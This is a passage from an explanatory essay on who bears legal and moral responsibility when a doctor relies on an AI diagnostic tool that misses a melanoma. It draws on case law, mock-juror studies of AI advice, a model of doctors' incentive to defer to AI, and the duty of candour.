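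They expect two rows to change as AI becomes common. A doctor who harms a patient by following the AI's advice to use the unusual drug may escape liability once competent doctors routinely follow such advice. A doctor who harms a patient by rejecting good advice to use it may eventually become liable. They think the second change is unlikely to come soon, because American courts usually protect a doctor who does what a respectable minority of the profession does, even if the practice is out of date. They also don't expect courts to accept blind obedience. A doctor would be expected to refuse if an AI system told her to give a pregnant woman a large dose of thalidomide for mild nausea.

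In the skin clinic case, liability depends largely on how the man's mole looked. If a competent doctor would have thought it harmless, sending him home was standard care, and the tool's error does not strengthen his case. If it was dark, lopsided and growing, a competent doctor would have removed it or sent him to a specialist. His doctor would then have departed from standard care by sending him home because the AI tool had cleared the mole, and courts would probably hold her liable for an error she could have detected without understanding the tool.

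A patient who sues over a delayed diagnosis also has to prove that the delay harmed him. In Gregg v Scott (2005), an English doctor told a man that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless. The nine-month delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost in the House of Lords because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) reports that France, Italy and many American states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery. This rule suits errors by AI tools well, since the best evidence about them also consists of probabilities.

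He could also sue the clinic. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, but if the doctor wasn't negligent, that claim fails along with the one against her. He would then have to show that the clinic was negligent. American hospitals have a duty to check doctors' competence before letting them practise, and the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* suggests that a patient might argue that a hospital which adopts an AI system is in a sense hiring it. This argument is promising for patients because it focuses on whoever decided to trust the tool.

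By 2024, Price and colleagues had found no case that directly addressed how AI changes the standard of care, and there still seems to be no authoritative ruling. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. HSJ reported in July 2026 that the GMC, the doctors' regulator, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and had closed six without an investigation and one after investigating.

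### How mock jurors judge

Researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases because real ones are scarce and most settle in private. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and her doctor either followed the advice or chose the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers, excluding those from people who had misunderstood the story or taken the survey twice.

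In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. A higher rating means participants thought the decision was more reasonable.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
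| Followed wrong advice to give the larger dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Rejected right advice to give the larger dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Rejected right advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Price and colleagues would expect a doctor who gave the larger dose to lose in court, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Yet in 2020, participants thought a doctor who followed the AI's wrong advice to give the larger dose was more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. In 2023, their judgments of these two doctors did not differ meaningfully. All three groups of participants judged most harshly the doctor who gave the larger dose after the AI had rightly advised the standard one, but Americans judged her much less harshly in 2023 than in 2020. The second study used different participants and a slightly different question, so these differences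 may not mean that people's attitudes have changed.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because independent medical experts strongly influence negligence cases in German courts. The doctors found it about equally reasonable to follow the AI's advice whether or not the dose it recommended was standard. If such experts advise courts accordingly, following unusual AI advice may be less risky than the legal analysis suggests.

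In these experiments the patient always came to harm, so the doctors who followed the AI had received wrong advice and the doctors who rejected it had received right advice. Participants may have been reacting to a missed opportunity to prevent harm rather than to a doctor disobeying the AI. Real lawsuits are similar, because patients who do well after their doctor overrules an AI have no reason to sue.

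Radiology provides a closer comparison with the mole. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. In one of the experiment's two stories, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

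Some participants also learned how often the system was wrong when it reported no bleeding (its false omission rate). For the mole tool, this is the 1 in 442. Among those who learned the rate and read that the AI had also missed the bleeding, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as magic, and feel more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because this radiologist had agreed with the AI. Perhaps the rate made participants think that agreeing with the AI was reasonable. Either way, a doctor who can tell a court the tool's error rate has a better defence than one who can only say that the tool reached the same conclusion.

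The same group later tested whether blame depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. If he had also read it beforehand, 53% thought so. His error was the same in both cases, so participants were apparently judging how he had reached his conclusion. Sparrow and Hatherley think people should judge decisions this way, though it isn't obvious that the extra reading made this error more excusable. The experiment also used only a case in which the AI was right, so it can't show whether looking first would protect the doctor whose tool missed a melanoma.

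### The pressure to agree

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. Patients would face extra tests and anxiety. Wei and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this pressure to agree. It uses invented costs, so it shows what doctors would have reason to do under certain assumptions and is not evidence of what they do.

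Let *p* be the chance that an opaque tool is right, and *L* the cost to the doctor of bearing all the liability for an error. In the model, she bears all of it if she disagrees with the tool and the tool is right. If she agrees and the tool is wrong, she can point out that it misled her too, so she bears a smaller cost *S* and the manufacturer may bear the rest. Her expected costs are then

$$\text{agreeing: } (1-p)S \qquad \text{disagreeing: } pL$$

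and agreeing is cheaper whenever

$$p > \frac{S}{S+L}$$

If a doctor would be blamed equally for an error whether she agreed with the tool or overruled it, she minimizes her blame by agreeing with any tool that is right more than half the time. If agreeing cuts her blame for an error to a quarter, she minimizes it by agreeing even with a tool that is right only 21% of the time, though this would be terrible for her patients. The mock jurors' verdicts on the brain scan roughly indicate the real ratio. About 50% held the radiologist liable when he and the AI were both wrong, and about 75% did when he was wrong and the AI was right. These figures give a threshold of 50/(50 + 75), or 40%.

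Wei and colleagues call agreement for this reason a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors put protection from lawsuits ahead of their patients' interests. They contrast the opaque tool with an "AI Colleague", whose conclusions are fully explained. Since the doctor can examine its reasons, she faces the full penalty for following it into an error, so she gains by checking. In their model, her diligence ranges from 0 to 1. If the tool's explanations are perfect, she does better by judging each case for herself when her diligence is above 0.5. If the tool is right 70% of the time and its explanations are half as good, she needs a diligence of about 0.81, and a less diligent doctor would do better to agree every time.

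The danger identified in the model is real, but the model's argument for explanations is circular because it rests on the premise that better explanations help doctors catch errors. Explanations gave the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment little help. Another premise is that errors are easier to catch when the tool is more accurate, but a doctor who seldom sees an error gets little practice at spotting one.

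It also treats all disagreements alike, which would be a mistake in the skin clinic. A patient whose melanoma the doctor missed may sue for far more than a patient with an unneeded scar. A frightened doctor would therefore follow the tool whenever it flags a mole and overrule it whenever she has the slightest doubt about a mole it has cleared. The man would have benefited from this, but so many other patients would have unneeded operations that the clinic would be better off without the tool.

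Courts could reduce the pressure by asking what grounds the doctor had at the time, both when she agreed with the AI and when she disagreed. Sokol recommends that clinicians have a reason for accepting or rejecting AI advice other than the fact that a system produced it, and that they write that reason down. A tool's tested accuracy on patients like hers would meet this standard, and so would her own examination of the mole.

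### What she owes without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People will try to comfort him by saying he couldn't have helped it, but they would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. The doctor is in a similar position because, even if she did everything right, she was the one who told the man he could go home.

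She first owes him the truth about what happened, without waiting for him to ask. He may believe that the cancer started after his visit, and only the clinic knows that the tool cleared the same mole a year earlier. Since 2014, NHS organisations in England have had a legal duty of candour, which applies even if nobody was at fault. If an unexpected incident during care causes a patient significant harm, they must tell the patient, apologise, explain what they know so far and say how they will find out more.

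Doctors may worry that an apology will lose them a lawsuit. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales is not in itself an admission of negligence. Openness may even make lawsuits less likely. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began disclosing its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters, although claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

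An apology without an account would leave the man guessing. If the doctor had examined the mole first, she could say:

"Before I saw the program's result, I looked at your mole and thought it was harmless. The program cleared it too. About one in 442 moles it clears turns out to be cancer, and yours was one of them. I'm so sorry. I don't know why it missed yours, and I may never find out, but I can show you what I wrote that day and tell you why we trusted the program."

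If she hadn't looked, she would have to tell him that too, however much it helped his lawyer. He might still be angry, and he wouldn't have to forgive her just because she acted reasonably. But he would know whether anyone could have done better, which he couldn't learn from being told "the computer made a mistake".

The clinic can start to repair the harm by getting the patient an urgent appointment with a cancer specialist and sending over the old photograph. It can also help with his costs while lawyers or a compensation fund decide who should pay. If the tool missed his melanoma because of a new lamp in the consulting room, it may have missed other patients' melanomas for the same reason. The clinic should have a dermatologist recheck every photograph taken since the lamp arrived and call back anyone whose mole looks suspicious.
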